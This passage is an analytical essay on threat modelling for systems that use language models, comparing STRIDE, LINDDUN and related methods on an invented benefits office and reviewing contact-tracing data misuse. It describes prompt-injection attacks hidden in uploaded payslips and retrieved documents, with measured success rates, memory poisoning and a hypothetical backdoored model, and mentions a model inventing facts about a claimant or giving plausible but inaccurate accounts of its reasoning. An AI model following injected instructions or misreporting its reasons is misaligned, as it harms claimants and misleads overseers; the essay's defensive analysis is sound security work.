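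The new meanings are easy to remember but narrower than the old ones. The former partner who logs in as a tenant is not impersonating a model, and the claimant who finds the approval page is not bypassing a model's safety training, so a team that replaced the original table with this one could miss both threats. Using the new meanings as extra examples is safer.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 attack prompts and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put markers around the emails. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the case closest to the payslip, the success rate fell from 75% to 10%. These figures look rounded, since 30 trials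 cannot give exactly 75%. At a 10% success rate, a claimant who uploaded seven doctored documents would have a better than even chance that at least one worked, if each attempt were independent.

The experiment mainly measures the defences. It doesn't show that the new table finds more threats than the old one, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE. The chatbot also ran on Llama-3-8b, a small model that was two years old, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other models.

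*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, the planting of false information in a model's memory, and unsafe use of tools. An analyst who works through all seven categories will at least think about prompt injection. But the other six categories each correspond to a violated property, which points towards a defence. A is defined only by the kind of system under attack, so the analyst still has to work out a defence for each threat in it.

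ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Three models that can read images examine a diagram separately, and a fourth combines their answers. Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 artificial diagrams. Before this training, one of them found only prompt injection in a sample diagram, but afterwards it also found memory poisoning and unsafe tool use. The paper concludes that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but its evidence consists of examples like this one and training curves that show signs of overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). The paper gives no figure for how many threats the system finds or how many it reports falsely.

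Shostack (2026), whose earlier work did much to establish per-element analysis, concedes in *PHANTOM-B* that STRIDE "may not always respond to the unique threats" from language models. He leaves the STRIDE table unchanged and offers a second list to use alongside it. Its eight entries are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as if it were a person), non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and biases. A team applies STRIDE to the whole system and the second list only to the parts that use a language model.

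Shostack intends the entries to prompt thought, not to sort threats, so a team need not argue over where a threat belongs. In the invented office, the list would add eight questions about the model. Over-reliance would lead someone to ask whether caseworkers accept drafts because checking them takes too long. Non-explainability would lead someone to ask what the office would tell the tribunal about a refusal. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't help, because it would produce a plausible account rather than an accurate one.

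This looks like the most practical of the four approaches for a deployer, because it keeps the original questions and skips threats that only a model's developer could address. However, there is little evidence of how well it works. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) describes how Shostack's firm developed the list on its own projects and then with cloud companies, banks and other clients, but gives no test results.

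### Three AI-aware methods on one company's system

A better test is to apply several methods to the same real system, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did in July 2026 with the small company's system for emails and market reports. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight, and chose three methods designed for systems with generative AI. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for each group of AI assets. ADMIn groups attacks by whether they target the training data, the model or its inputs. The software tool ThreatFinderAI adds symbols for prompts and models to the diagram and takes its threats from public databases.

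Three of the system's 10 processes use a language model, which the company rents through Microsoft's cloud. Applying the ordinary STRIDE table to the whole diagram would produce at least 166 questions, but the researchers examined only four processes and the flows in and out of them.

They scored the methods against ten risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. All three methods found that sensitive information could leak, that someone could poison data or models, and that oversized inputs could overload the system. Only the AI-as-a-Service framework, the one based on STRIDE, missed prompt injection.

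All three methods missed five of the ten risks: the supply chain, excessive agency (OWASP's term for giving a model too much freedom to act), unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of the developer's instructions to the model, and misinformation. Another risk, which concerns the numerical indexes that some systems use to search documents, didn't apply here. Of the nine relevant risks, the STRIDE-based method covered three and the other two methods covered four each.

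That difference of one depends on a judgement about labels. The STRIDE-based framework includes "evasion", in which an attacker manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour or get around its intended logic. This is close to prompt injection, but the researchers gave no credit for it because their policy was to leave out doubtful matches. They did give credit for poisoned data, which the framework doesn't list explicitly, because an analyst could treat it as tampering. If they had been as lenient about evasion, all three methods would have scored four.

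The other misses don't depend on this kind of judgement. They matter more to a deployer whose system acts on text from outsiders and uses a model that another company controls, as the invented office's system does.

When the seven developers rated the methods on a six-point scale, ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven measures, including the effort of regular use. The developers valued the warnings about prompt injection, poisoned data and leaks. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team on its own wouldn't have spotted the risk of leaks through cloud services. To use such methods regularly, the developers wanted templates, a short training session and a link to their work-tracking system.

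The developers gave the methods low marks for finding socio-technical threats, which involve people and organisations as well as software. These marks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the developers never applied the methods and had read a report that included each method's score against the OWASP list. They already knew that no method had found excessive agency, which the researchers consider the closest item on the list to a socio-technical threat, so their marks may partly repeat the report's findings.

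The study also cannot show how much the adaptations helped, because it covered only one system and included no analysis with unmodified STRIDE. OWASP's list is also a limited benchmark. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack argues that a team cannot learn how its own system will fail from a list of general vulnerabilities. A method could match every item on OWASP's list and still miss a serious flaw in this company's design. Nobody compared the findings with a record of real failures.

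### Missing questions and missing shapes

When a method misses a threat, the analyst needs to know whether to change the questions or the diagram. One way to find out is to add the missing part to the diagram and ask the usual questions about it. If the analyst then finds the threat, the problem was that the diagram was incomplete.

By this test, the supply-chain gap comes mostly from the drawing. In their 2025 analysis, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the outside source of their model as an external entity, with an arrow for new versions. They then applied the ordinary spoofing question and asked whether an update really came from that source. The invented office's drawing has no such arrow, so none of its 80 questions concerns new versions of the model. A better drawing still wouldn't solve poisoning at the supplier, which Nagaraja and Bahsi left to the supplier's contract and which has partly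 legal remedies.

STRIDE's information disclosure category already covers leaks of the developer's instructions, and the model is already on the diagram. In his comparison of the lists, Shostack treats OWASP's entry for such leaks as a specific case of that category. Similarly, an analyst can find unsafe handling of output by asking about tampering on the arrow from the model to the letter generator. One question to ask there is what happens if the draft contains a web link or computer code. In both cases the analyst lacks an example, which a list like OWASP's can supply.

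Prompt injection does need a new question. The invented office's drawing already shows the payslip's whole route, and the analyst asks about tampering, disclosure and denial of service on each of the five arrows between the claimant and the model, which makes 15 questions. Adding shapes to the drawing would only produce more questions of the same kinds. For every flow that can end up in a prompt, the analyst should also ask who wrote the text and what would happen if the model followed it as an instruction.

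STRIDE misses excessive agency because of both its categories and the drawing. Elevation of privilege means gaining abilities without permission, but here the deployer has given too much permission. The arrows in the drawing show where data go, not what the recipient may do with them. In the invented office, the model can only send text to the letter generator and the log. If the office later let it update the case file, the drawing would have one more arrow and the analyst would have three more questions to ask, but none would be about whether the model should have that power.

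STRIDE's questions don't cover over-reliance on the model. The caseworker has been on the drawing from the start, but nothing in the STRIDE table prompts anyone to ask whether a caseworker with 60 letters to approve would notice a wrong one. Nagaraja and Bahsi knew about over-reliance from OWASP's list but excluded it by assuming that the model's outputs were trustworthy. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* now lists over-reliance as a risk of AI systems and tells teams to map the points where people approve the model's work. The invented office has only one such point, and it is the last check that could stop a hidden instruction from leading to a payment.

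## Finding privacy threats with LINDDUN

The STRIDE questions identified ways to cheat the invented benefits office, slow it down or break into it. LINDDUN's questions are mostly about what the office itself does with people's payslips when nobody is attacking it, which few of the STRIDE threats concern.

Under the element table, each of the two external entities gets three questions, and each of the 20 processes, data stores and data flows gets six. That makes 2 × 3 + 20 × 6 = 126 questions, compared with 80 for STRIDE on the same drawing. Data flows account for 36 of the 46 extra questions because each one gets six privacy questions but only three security questions.

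Only two of the 126 questions concern unawareness, one about the claimant and one about the caseworker. Neither covers the partner whose payslip the claimant uploads.

### Working through the flows

LINDDUN PRO, the current version for detailed analysis, examines each interaction separately, so the analyst also has to decide whether a threat arises at the source, the flow or the destination. Sion and colleagues assign a threat to the source if sharing the data causes it, as when a browser sends the same cookie to every website. A threat belongs to the flow if someone could learn something from data in transit, including who is communicating with whom. It belongs to the destination if the recipient could store or process the data in a harmful way.

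In NIST's interaction table, which uses the current names of the threat types, most flows have 18 places to check, but a flow that starts at an external entity has 17. Two of the invented office's 12 flows start at an external entity, so its total is 10 × 18 + 2 × 17 = 214. Unawareness now accounts for 24 questions instead of two. This fits Sion and colleagues' observation that a flow can harm a data subject who takes no part in it. For example, when the document index passes someone's wages to the retrieval service, the analyst has to ask whether that person knows about it.

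At each place, the analyst consults a threat tree, which divides a threat type into narrower "characteristics", each with a code. For example, L.2.2.1 is linking that builds a profile of an individual. If a characteristic applies, the analyst writes down how the threat could happen. If none applies, the analyst explains why and moves on.

In NIST's genomic example, a clerk hands a sample to a technician who is known to work on a particular disease, so anyone who sees the handover can link the donor to that disease. For this flow, NIST kept the linking threat and dismissed the other six types, each with a short reason. The example's nine flows have about 160 places to check, but the analysis recorded only ten threats, seven of them linking. A total of 214 questions is therefore manageable, because an analyst can dismiss most of them in a sentence each.

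The reasons for ruling out a threat also need checking. NIST ruled out unawareness for the first flow because the donor had given informed consent, but a genome also reveals information about the donor's siblings, who had not consented. Similarly, an analyst at the invented office might rule out unawareness because claimants accept the terms when they open an account, but that doesn't cover a claimant's partner who never opened one.

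NIST also uses a second method, PANOPTIC, to describe attacks on the whole system. It considers LINDDUN's threats too abstract on their own, because a real attack usually has several steps and involves more than one flow. NIST keeps a PANOPTIC attack only if LINDDUN threats support it. In the worked example, every attack had support, so this check removed none.

### Seven findings in the invented office

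Here is one finding for each type, with the place where it arises:

| Threat | Flow | Place | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Retrieval service to model | Destination | The vendor matches prompts from different months by rent, landlord and street, and pieces together one tenant's history. |
| Identifying | Retrieval service to model | Source | The office removes names from prompts, but only one tenant on the street drives a tram and has triplets. |
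| Non-repudiation | Model to log | Destination | A tenant's uploaded letter complains about the landlord. The log keeps it word for word, so the tenant can't deny it if the landlord finds out. |
| Detecting | Web portal to claimant | Source | The login page shows "wrong password" for people with an account and "unknown user" for everyone else. |
| Data Disclosure | Retrieval service to model | Source | The prompt contains a whole payslip, including trade union dues, when the decision needs only the wage. |
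| Unawareness and Unintervenability | Document index to retrieval service | Destination | The claimant's partner doesn't know that a vendor's model will process their wages, and has no way to object. |
| Non-compliance | Retrieval service to model | Destination | The vendor uses the prompts to improve its products, and the office has no legal ground for sharing data for that purpose. |

The login page shows a different message depending on whether an email address has an account. A landlord who doesn't want tenants on benefits could enter an applicant's address and use the message to try to infer whether they receive benefits. Sion and colleagues list the same flaw among their examples, and MDN suggests asking about it for any login. Showing the same message in both cases would fix it.

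Four of the seven findings concern the arrow from the retrieval service to the model. The office could reduce all four by sending less data, for instance the wage and the month instead of the payslip. It couldn't remove them, because the number of children may affect the award, so the tenant with triplets would still be easy to recognise.

Most of these findings involve no intruder. The vendor is the recipient in all four cases, so encrypting the prompts in transit does not remove the threats, though an office that worried only about breaches would then consider the data flow safe.

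### A false fact about a claimant

Suppose the model drafts a refusal and gives a made-up reason, that the claimant "lives with a partner who earns 1,400 a month". The claimant lives alone, and no document in the invented office mentions a partner.

An analyst could easily miss this with the older lists, because nobody tampered with anything and nobody learned a secret, which was what "disclosure" meant in LINDDUN in 2018. The non-compliance questions could reveal the problem, since accuracy is a principle of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the analyst would first have to think of the model's output as personal data about the claimant. Liao and colleagues made this easier in 2026 by adding "fabrication" to LINDDUN's Data Disclosure tree. They worry that people will treat false personal data as accurate.

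The drawing shows where the invented partner would go. The log receives a copy of the draft before the caseworker sees the letter, so correcting the letter doesn't change the copy in the log. If the caseworker misses the error, the portal writes the decision to the case file. The retrieval service takes facts from the case file for later prompts, so the next draft may mention the partner again. A careful caseworker who checks the file will then find a record that seems to confirm that the partner exists.

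The office could break this loop by storing only facts that a caseworker has confirmed against a document and keeping the text of decisions out of later prompts. It also needs a way to apply the claimant's correction to every copy, including the log.

If a team includes this error in its LINDDUN analysis, it has to ask who has seen the false fact, whether the claimant can find out about it and whether anyone can delete it. A team that considers only the model's reliability may stop once errors become rare. It is still reasonable to object that this is an ordinary mistake and not a privacy threat. Data Disclosure is an odd fit, since it covers handling more personal data than necessary and these data aren't real. Shostack's list for language models would also lead a team to the same error, under hallucination.

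### Extending LINDDUN to generative AI

Fabrication is part of a larger extension that Liao and colleagues, from KU Leuven and a Huawei research centre in Munich, published in March 2026. They built on LINDDUN partly because they think stand-alone frameworks are hard to reuse and maintain. Sion, Van Landuyt and Joosen had already argued in *Leveraging the domain experts* (2024) that general threat lists leave too much to the analyst, who has to translate each entry for a particular field. Much of the specialised knowledge that would help is in research papers, where practitioners can't readily use it.

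The extension starts from a literature review and a case study. For the review, Liao and colleagues searched 13 conferences and journals for work on privacy in language models and other generative models, then added papers from recent surveys and some influential work from elsewhere. The review covered 65 papers, although their introduction gives the number as 58. They sorted the leaks described in these papers into six attacker models according to what leaks and who can exploit it.

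The table applies these to the invented office. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised data.

| Attacker model | What happens | Share of papers | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to system | The system collects, infers or coaxes out more than the user needs to give | 13% | The vendor infers a claimant's health from the prompts |
| System to user | A user gets training data, other people's records or hidden instructions from the output | 45% | A letter contains a neighbour's rent |
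| Pre-training to fine-tuning | A company that fine-tunes a model recovers data from its original training | 13% | Doesn't arise, because the office doesn't train the model |
| System to agent | A compromised model extracts data from the application that uses it | 4% | The model has a hidden backdoor that exposes case data |
| Agent to system | A model that can use tools or files passes data to outsiders, by mistake or because someone tricks it | 13% | Becomes a threat if the office lets the model search other databases |
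| Residual leakage | Parties that share memory or computation read traces of each other's data | 24% | Another customer of the vendor reconstructs a prompt |

The shares add up to 112%, presumably because some papers describe more than one kind of leak. Nearly half the papers are about what a user can get out of a model. Liao and colleagues point out that company systems have many components that exchange data, often across organisational boundaries, which creates further risks. The invented office sends personal data to its vendor with every claim, so a deployer who took priorities from the literature could easily focus on the wrong threats.

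For the case study, three researchers applied LINDDUN PRO to a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own records, such as how many days of holiday they have left. They found 127 privacy threats, which two industry practitioners then reviewed. For example, employees might tell the chatbot too much because they don't know what it needs. An outside AI provider could combine an employee's successive questions into a profile and use it for advertising. The logs also contain voice recordings, which would make it hard for an employee to deny having asked about a sensitive subject.

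### The new entries

Liao and colleagues considered adding a characteristic wherever the existing trees had no suitable one. They found that linking, identifying, non-repudiation and detecting needed no additions, and they added nine characteristics in total to the other three threat types.

Data Disclosure gained two characteristics, one for fabrication and one for reversible intermediate data. A generative system turns text into long lists of numbers while it works. Researchers have recovered the original text from some of these lists, even though they can look meaningless to a person. Many retrieval services store such lists to find passages with a similar meaning. If the invented office's index works this way, a payslip might still be recoverable after its text is deleted, as long as the numbers are kept.

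Unawareness and Unintervenability gained five characteristics. Four of them come from splitting two existing entries, one on access to personal data and one on correcting or erasing it, to cover training data and invented data. A clerk can find a claimant's case file by name and delete it, but there is no similar way to find a person in a trained model, and an invented fact may not exist until a prompt produces it. Someone who asks for a copy of their data could therefore receive a complete and correct file, and the model could still generate a false statement about them the following week.

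The fifth is interference with personal decisions. Liao and colleagues describe chatbots that tell people what they want to hear or push them towards drastic steps. The chatbot in their case study might also confirm an employee's holiday and later deny doing so. In the invented office, a refusal letter could state that an appeal is unlikely to succeed, and a tenant might then give up the right to a hearing because of a sentence that no official chose to write. Some teams would call this a safety problem, and it is far from the leaks that most privacy analysis covers, but nothing in the STRIDE table would have led anyone to consider it.

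The Non-compliance category gained one characteristic for breaches of the EU AI Act and another for departures from AI standards and good practice.

The extension also includes 100 examples, each with a tag such as "chatbot" or "agentic" (for systems that act on a user's behalf). A team can filter the trees by tag to see only what applies to its system. About 40% of the examples apply beyond chatbots and agents. This helps the invented office, because its model drafts letters and never interacts with claimants.

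### How far to trust the extension

Liao and colleagues tested the extended framework on a more complicated system, an assistant for a phone or laptop that operates other apps, passes tasks to agents in the cloud and remembers things about its user. It can book travel, order food and write messages. Three researchers listed 98 privacy threats. Nine of these rested on a characteristic that the extension had added. The researchers found no threat that needed a further characteristic, but they added 36 examples.

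About nine in ten threats therefore fitted characteristics that LINDDUN already had, even though an assistant that acts by itself on someone's phone is very different from the software LINDDUN was designed for. This is a good reason to keep the framework, especially for an organisation whose staff already know it.

The 9% is less informative about how much the new entries matter. To save effort, the researchers left out interactions that don't involve generative AI, such as telemetry, and those they had already analysed for the chatbot. The first omission probably raised the share of threats that needed a new characteristic, and the second may have lowered it. A count also gives every threat the same weight. In the invented office, fabrication would count as one threat among many, even though it could lead to a tenant losing their home.

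Leaving out telemetry is also a problem for a privacy analysis. Sion, Van Landuyt and Joosen list both telemetry and language models as technologies that can harm privacy. In the invented office, the document reader might crash on a badly scanned payslip and send the software's maker an error report with the payslip attached. An analyst who copied the scope of the assistant study would miss that flow.

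The test wasn't independent either. Several of the researchers come from the group that develops LINDDUN, and according to the paper's ethics statement, everyone who took part in the case studies was directly involved in the research. People who use their own framework to look for gaps in it are likely to miss some. The extension is for software engineers without deep knowledge of generative AI, but no such engineers tried it. No one analysed the assistant with the original LINDDUN to see which threats the additions had helped to find. The full trees and lists of threats are available only on request.

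Little evidence exists for the older versions of LINDDUN either. Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* that few studies describe how such methods work in practice. For now, the extension's examples are probably its most useful part, because a team can judge whether each one applies to its system.

Plot4AI, a deck of 138 cards about threats from AI, is another source of examples. Its categories extend to safety and human rights, and Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* recommends its very specific questions to teams that are short of ideas. Liao and colleagues object that Plot4AI has no procedure for identifying threats from a system's design. A team could get around this by following LINDDUN PRO's procedure and using some of the questions from the cards.

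### Awareness and law

LINDDUN already covers more than software, because it includes questions about unawareness and non-compliance, two categories with no equivalent in STRIDE. Together they make up 22 of the 126 questions in the element table and 46 of the 214 in the interaction table.

However, the compliance questions are broad, and an analyst who asks 20 times whether some part of the system might break a law needs to know which laws to consider. The new entry for the EU AI Act helps little, because the non-compliance tree was the only one to receive no examples. AEPD's *An Introduction to LIINE4DU 1.0* (2024) describes LINDDUN as robust and mature, but reports drawbacks when the agency used it for GDPR compliance and for data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The agency has developed its own variant with different categories,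 and stresses that a threat model doesn't replace an impact assessment.

The European research project PDP4E (2020) divides non-compliance into smaller parts, including an unlawful ground for using data, an undefined purpose, and categories of data subject that nobody has noticed. Checking for the last of these would have helped the invented office, which left the claimant's partner out of its system diagram.

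*Modelling Technique for GDPR-compliance* (Azam, Michala and colleagues, 2024) adds legal roles to the diagram, with shapes for the data subject, the controller (the organisation responsible for the data), the processor (a company that handles data for the controller) and the supervisory authority. It also adds a mechanism for reporting breaches and provides rules for Microsoft's threat modelling tool. Under one of these rules, a system with no way to report a breach has an accountability threat, even if its security is otherwise perfect. In the paper's only demonstration, a telehealth service, the diagram showed patients giving consent but no way for them to request erasure, so the tool would report a threat to the right to erasure and none to consent.

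These rules are much more concrete than "handling data against law", but their results depend on what the analyst draws. If the analyst labels an arrow "consent provided", the tool reports no consent threat, even if patients didn't understand the form. The consent rule would also mislead the invented office by reporting a missing consent that the office doesn't need. A public body that decides on benefits would normally rely on a legal duty or the public interest instead, both of which the GDPR accepts.

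A bigger limitation is that these questions only check the system against rules the analyst already knows. Suppose the invented office has answered every compliance question, and the tribunal then decides that refusal letters must explain how the office calculated the claimant's income. The software hasn't changed and the drawing is as accurate as before, but every refusal waiting to go out now breaks the law. The office needs to know who reads the tribunal's decisions, how quickly that person can stop the letters, and whether the vendor has to approve changes to the drafts.

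Adding the tribunal to the drawing as an external entity wouldn't help. The office would then ask LINDDUN's three questions for that type: whether someone could link the tribunal's data, whether someone could identify the tribunal, and whether the tribunal knows how others use its data. Those questions make sense for a tenant, but the office needs to ask what the tribunal can order the office to do.

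## The contact-tracing extension and how far it carries over to AI

*Target Privacy Threat Modeling for COVID-19 Exposure Notification Systems* (Gangavarapu, Singh and colleagues, September 2020) argued that STRIDE, LINDDUN and similar frameworks cover software thoroughly but fall short on "the integrated nature of hardware, humans, regulations, and software". Its own method, TPTM, was meant to cover law and people as well as software. Most of the researchers belonged to the PathCheck Foundation, which made contact-tracing apps. Police, regulators and careless contractors soon caused problems for contact-tracing data, so we can compare the threats TPTM listed with what happened.

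### How exposure notification works

A contact-tracing app records which phones have been near each other so that it can warn people who spent time close to someone infectious. Many countries used exposure notification, a design by Google and Apple. As AppCensus explains in *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data*, each phone broadcasts a random-looking code over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from other phones. The code changes about every 15 minutes so that nobody can track a phone by its code.

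The phone derives all of a day's codes from a single key. If the owner tests positive and agrees to share the key, the health authority publishes it. Every other phone then downloads the key, works out the codes that the infected person's phone broadcast, and looks for them among the codes it has received. Each phone makes this comparison itself, so the authority doesn't learn who met whom. However, anyone who recorded codes in several places can use the published key to tell which of those codes came from the same phone.

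Other countries chose a centralised design, in which the operators can identify every user and look up that person's contacts. Gangavarapu and colleagues give Singapore's TraceTogether as their example.

### TPTM step by step

The method begins with eight privacy principles, based on the GDPR and related guidance. For example, purpose binding means using data only for purposes fixed in advance, and proportionality means that the risk to privacy must be in proportion to the benefit for public health. These principles set the scope of the analysis, so an app that works as its designers intended can still fail the analysis.

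The analyst then lists the parties under three legal roles: data subject, controller and processor. Next, the analyst lists the assets, which include servers, databases, mobile apps and app stores. Because the assets depend on the architecture, Gangavarapu and colleagues combined those of centralised, partly decentralised and fully decentralised systems into one list.

TPTM replaces the data flow diagram with an information flow diagram, which follows identifying information through the system in functional or business terms. Gangavarapu and colleagues objected that a data flow diagram represents how designers intend data to move, so it cannot show how an app looks to an attacker. The analyst uses the information flow diagram to sort the data into direct identifiers, such as a name; indirect identifiers, such as an age; and data that doesn't identify anyone.

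The next step separates an attacker's goals from their capabilities. TPTM has ten goals, including surveillance and secondary use (using someone's data for a new purpose without their consent). It has six capabilities: coercion, data disclosure, eavesdropping, replay, spoofing and tampering. One threat can serve several goals, which is an advantage over STRIDE. An analyst who can't decide whether prompt injection is spoofing or tampering could record both.

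Each threat's entry lists the capability, the goals, the likely attackers and the identifiers involved, along with a short description. For example, one coercion entry describes authorities who use a subpoena to make someone disclose what the app has stored. The goals are to compromise stored data and to identify people, and the authorities learn whom the user has met. A final table matches the threats with remedies, such as collecting less data, encrypting traffic and giving users control over sharing.

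### Weaknesses in the method

The list has 15 entries but only 14 distinct threats, because two entries are identical. Both describe an attacker who uses Bluetooth receivers to build a profile of someone's movements. Two of the ten goals, detection and non-repudiation, don't appear in any entry.

Gangavarapu and colleagues claimed that their approach minimises false positives and overlooked threats, and gives "a consistent result regardless of who is doing the threat modeling". They tested none of these claims. Nobody applied STRIDE or LINDDUN to the same apps for comparison, and no second team of analysts repeated the work. The paper is also inconsistent, because its list of identifiers has infection status as indirect and IP addresses as direct, while its threat entries have them the other way round. If one group classified the same data in two ways, different groups probably would too.

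They also wrote that they had reproduced all the threats with software tools or from other researchers' experiments. That claim is believable for intercepted network traffic, but it is hard to see what it would mean to reproduce a subpoena.

The hardware threats in TPTM mostly concern Bluetooth. Five of the 14 threats involve Bluetooth signals and one involves a lost phone. Side channels get a sentence or two, and the servers that store the data have no entry of their own. This focus makes sense for an app that depends on Bluetooth, but it is much narrower than the word "hardware" in the paper's opening claim suggests.

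Coercion is TPTM's most original subject, but the paper's remedies for it are weak. TPTM marks six of its 14 threats as fully remedied, seven as only reduced, and one, the copying of genuine codes to distant places, as having no remedy. Three of the four coercion threats, including the subpoena, have only partial remedies. For all three, the remedy is to put users in control and make it easy for them to stop sharing data, which doesn't help much once a court order has arrived. The table of remedies also includes regulation, meaning strict institutional rules on the use of data, but lists no threats that it would address.

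### A new framework or more examples for an old one

Liao and colleagues cite TPTM as one of four attempts to define an entirely new framework, an approach they rejected when they extended LINDDUN. They argue that such frameworks, besides having problems with reuse and maintenance, are hard to fit into new workflows and often too abstract to apply or too specialised to use elsewhere. Their study of an AI assistant offers some support for extending LINDDUN instead, since few of the threats in it needed a new characteristic.

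TPTM has aged in a way that supports this objection. Its scope names particular software versions, such as version 1.5 of the Google and Apple interface, and Singapore has since dismantled TraceTogether. Meanwhile, LINDDUN has kept its seven threat types and gained new examples.

Gangavarapu and colleagues could reply that they did build on older work. Four of TPTM's ten goals are LINDDUN threat types under almost the same names, and spoofing and tampering come directly from STRIDE. They could also point out that an established framework's maintainers choose what to add to it. None of the characteristics that Liao and colleagues added concerns a court order or a person forcing someone else to open an app.

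The reply is a good reason to include TPTM's coercion entries, but not to create a separate framework for them. Anyone can extend LINDDUN, so a team could add "police require a user to hand over the phone" to its examples and keep using the diagram and tables the team already knows.

### What happened to the data

Two questions apply to each event below: whether a framework included the threat (the general kind of harm), and whether it included the path (who got the data from whom, and how). STRIDE and LINDDUN can hardly include the path, because their tables list only general categories and the analyst has to work out the rest. The comparison is also made in hindsight and covers only events that became public.

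**Police in Singapore.** In May 2020, police requested TraceTogether data for a murder investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) later told parliament that they got nothing useful because the suspect's phone didn't have the app. In June 2020, the minister in charge of the programme said the data would be "purely for contact tracing, period". That remained the public position until 4 January 2021, when a junior minister said that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) allows police to obtain any data for an investigation (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Ministers disclosed the murder case the next day. The minister who had made the promise admitted that he "had not thought of the CPC", according to MustShareNews' *Police Asked For TraceTogether Data To Solve Punggol Field Murder*.

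TPTM had listed this threat about three months before the public heard of the case, and it correctly identified how the police would get the data. A minister explained in BloombergQuint's *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder* that police could get it only by requiring someone to produce their phone or TraceTogether token. STRIDE would probably have missed the threat because the police had a right to the data. LINDDUN's non-repudiation category fits, since a record of nearby phones makes it hard to deny having been somewhere, but nothing in that category would lead an analyst to think of the police.

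The main remedy was legislation. In February 2021, parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Under the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), an official who misuses the data can go to prison for two years. The police's criminal investigation department must also approve each request. More than 80% of the population had the app or a token by then, so the government risked losing a lot of trust over one unsuccessful request. Police had still not made a second request by April 2022, according to Shanmugam (2022), the home affairs minister.

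The government deleted the tracing data by February 2024, except for the data from the murder case. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) explains that police will keep that data indefinitely because someone may challenge the conviction many years later. TPTM also has an entry for authorities that keep data permanently, but in that entry they link the data with other records to identify people, rather than keep it in case of an appeal.

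**Police in Germany.** The Luca app let people check in at restaurants and events by scanning a code. Its encryption required both the venue and the local health office to agree before anyone could read a guest's details. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) reports that the app's developers routinely refused police requests. In November 2021, a man suffered a fatal fall after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. Police looking for witnesses asked the health office for the guest list, and the office sent them a spreadsheet with the details of 48 people.

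The state's data protection commissioner, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, ruled this access unlawful in its *Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz 2022* (2023), because federal law allowed such data to be used only for tracing infections. Mainz prosecutors had already conceded that the request had "no legal basis", according to The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022). But the senior prosecutors who reviewed the case found the access lawful, as the state's justice minister reported in Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022).

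TPTM lists secondary use among the goals and authorities among the attackers, so it covers the threat, but it doesn't cover how the police in Mainz got the data. In its entries, authorities pressure the user or make it hard to withdraw consent, whereas the Mainz police asked another public office, which had legitimate access and didn't refuse. LINDDUN's non-compliance category covers the threat in general terms. STRIDE's information disclosure category covers it only if the police had no right to the data, and the authorities disagreed on whether they did.

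The justice minister's report lists other cases in which investigators used contact details, including two of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft. All of these involved paper lists. The threat therefore came from having a list of who was where, and an analyst who studied only Luca's software would have missed it.

**Code injection in Luca.** Luca also had a flaw that could have let an attacker send harmful code through the app into health offices' computers. AlgorithmWatch's *Vulnerability in contact tracing app Luca* reports that health authorities had asked about this danger and the company's chief executive had answered that such an attack was impossible. The developers later confirmed the bug and fixed it. STRIDE covers this threat under tampering and elevation of privilege. TPTM doesn't, because Gangavarapu and colleagues deliberately left out security attacks that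 don't directly affect privacy. That omission is unfortunate for an AI service because this attack is the closest thing in contact tracing to an instruction hidden in a payslip.

In February 2021, AppCensus told Google that Android phones were writing exposure data to the system log, a file that records what the phone's software is doing. The log contained the codes that a phone sent and received, and the current Bluetooth address of each phone it had detected. Ordinary apps can't read this log, but many apps that manufacturers preinstall can. AppCensus found 54 such apps on a Xiaomi phone and 89 on a Samsung phone.

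An app that collected the log could compare the phone's own codes with the published keys and learn that the owner had tested positive. With logs from many phones, a company could work out who had met whom. It could also look up the Bluetooth addresses in existing location databases and reconstruct where people had been. iPhone users were at risk too, because nearby Android phones recorded their codes.

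Google started to fix the problem before the findings became public, but an AppCensus founder said in The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private* that the company had dismissed his concerns until reporters called. The other founder said the fix meant removing one line of code. Neither AppCensus nor Google had any evidence that an app had collected the data. The mistake was in the supplier's software, and the Dutch public health service had not changed anything. The Dutch government still stopped its app from sending warnings for 48 hours while it checked whether the data were safe, according to KSAT's *Dutch government pauses coronavirus app over data leak fears* (2021).

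TPTM came close to identifying this problem. It warns that third-party tools leak data, and gives the example of diagnostic data that Android phones send to Google. But the actual path was a log on the phone that other companies' apps could read. TPTM lists "transaction logging data" among the data that do not identify anyone, which would give an analyst little reason to check the log. STRIDE and LINDDUN both have suitable categories, but their questions would have helped only if someone had drawn the log as a data store.

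AppCensus stressed that the error was in the implementation, not the design. That is a fair defence of all three frameworks, since an analyst working from a design can't find every coding mistake, but the analyst could still have asked who can read the phone's logs.

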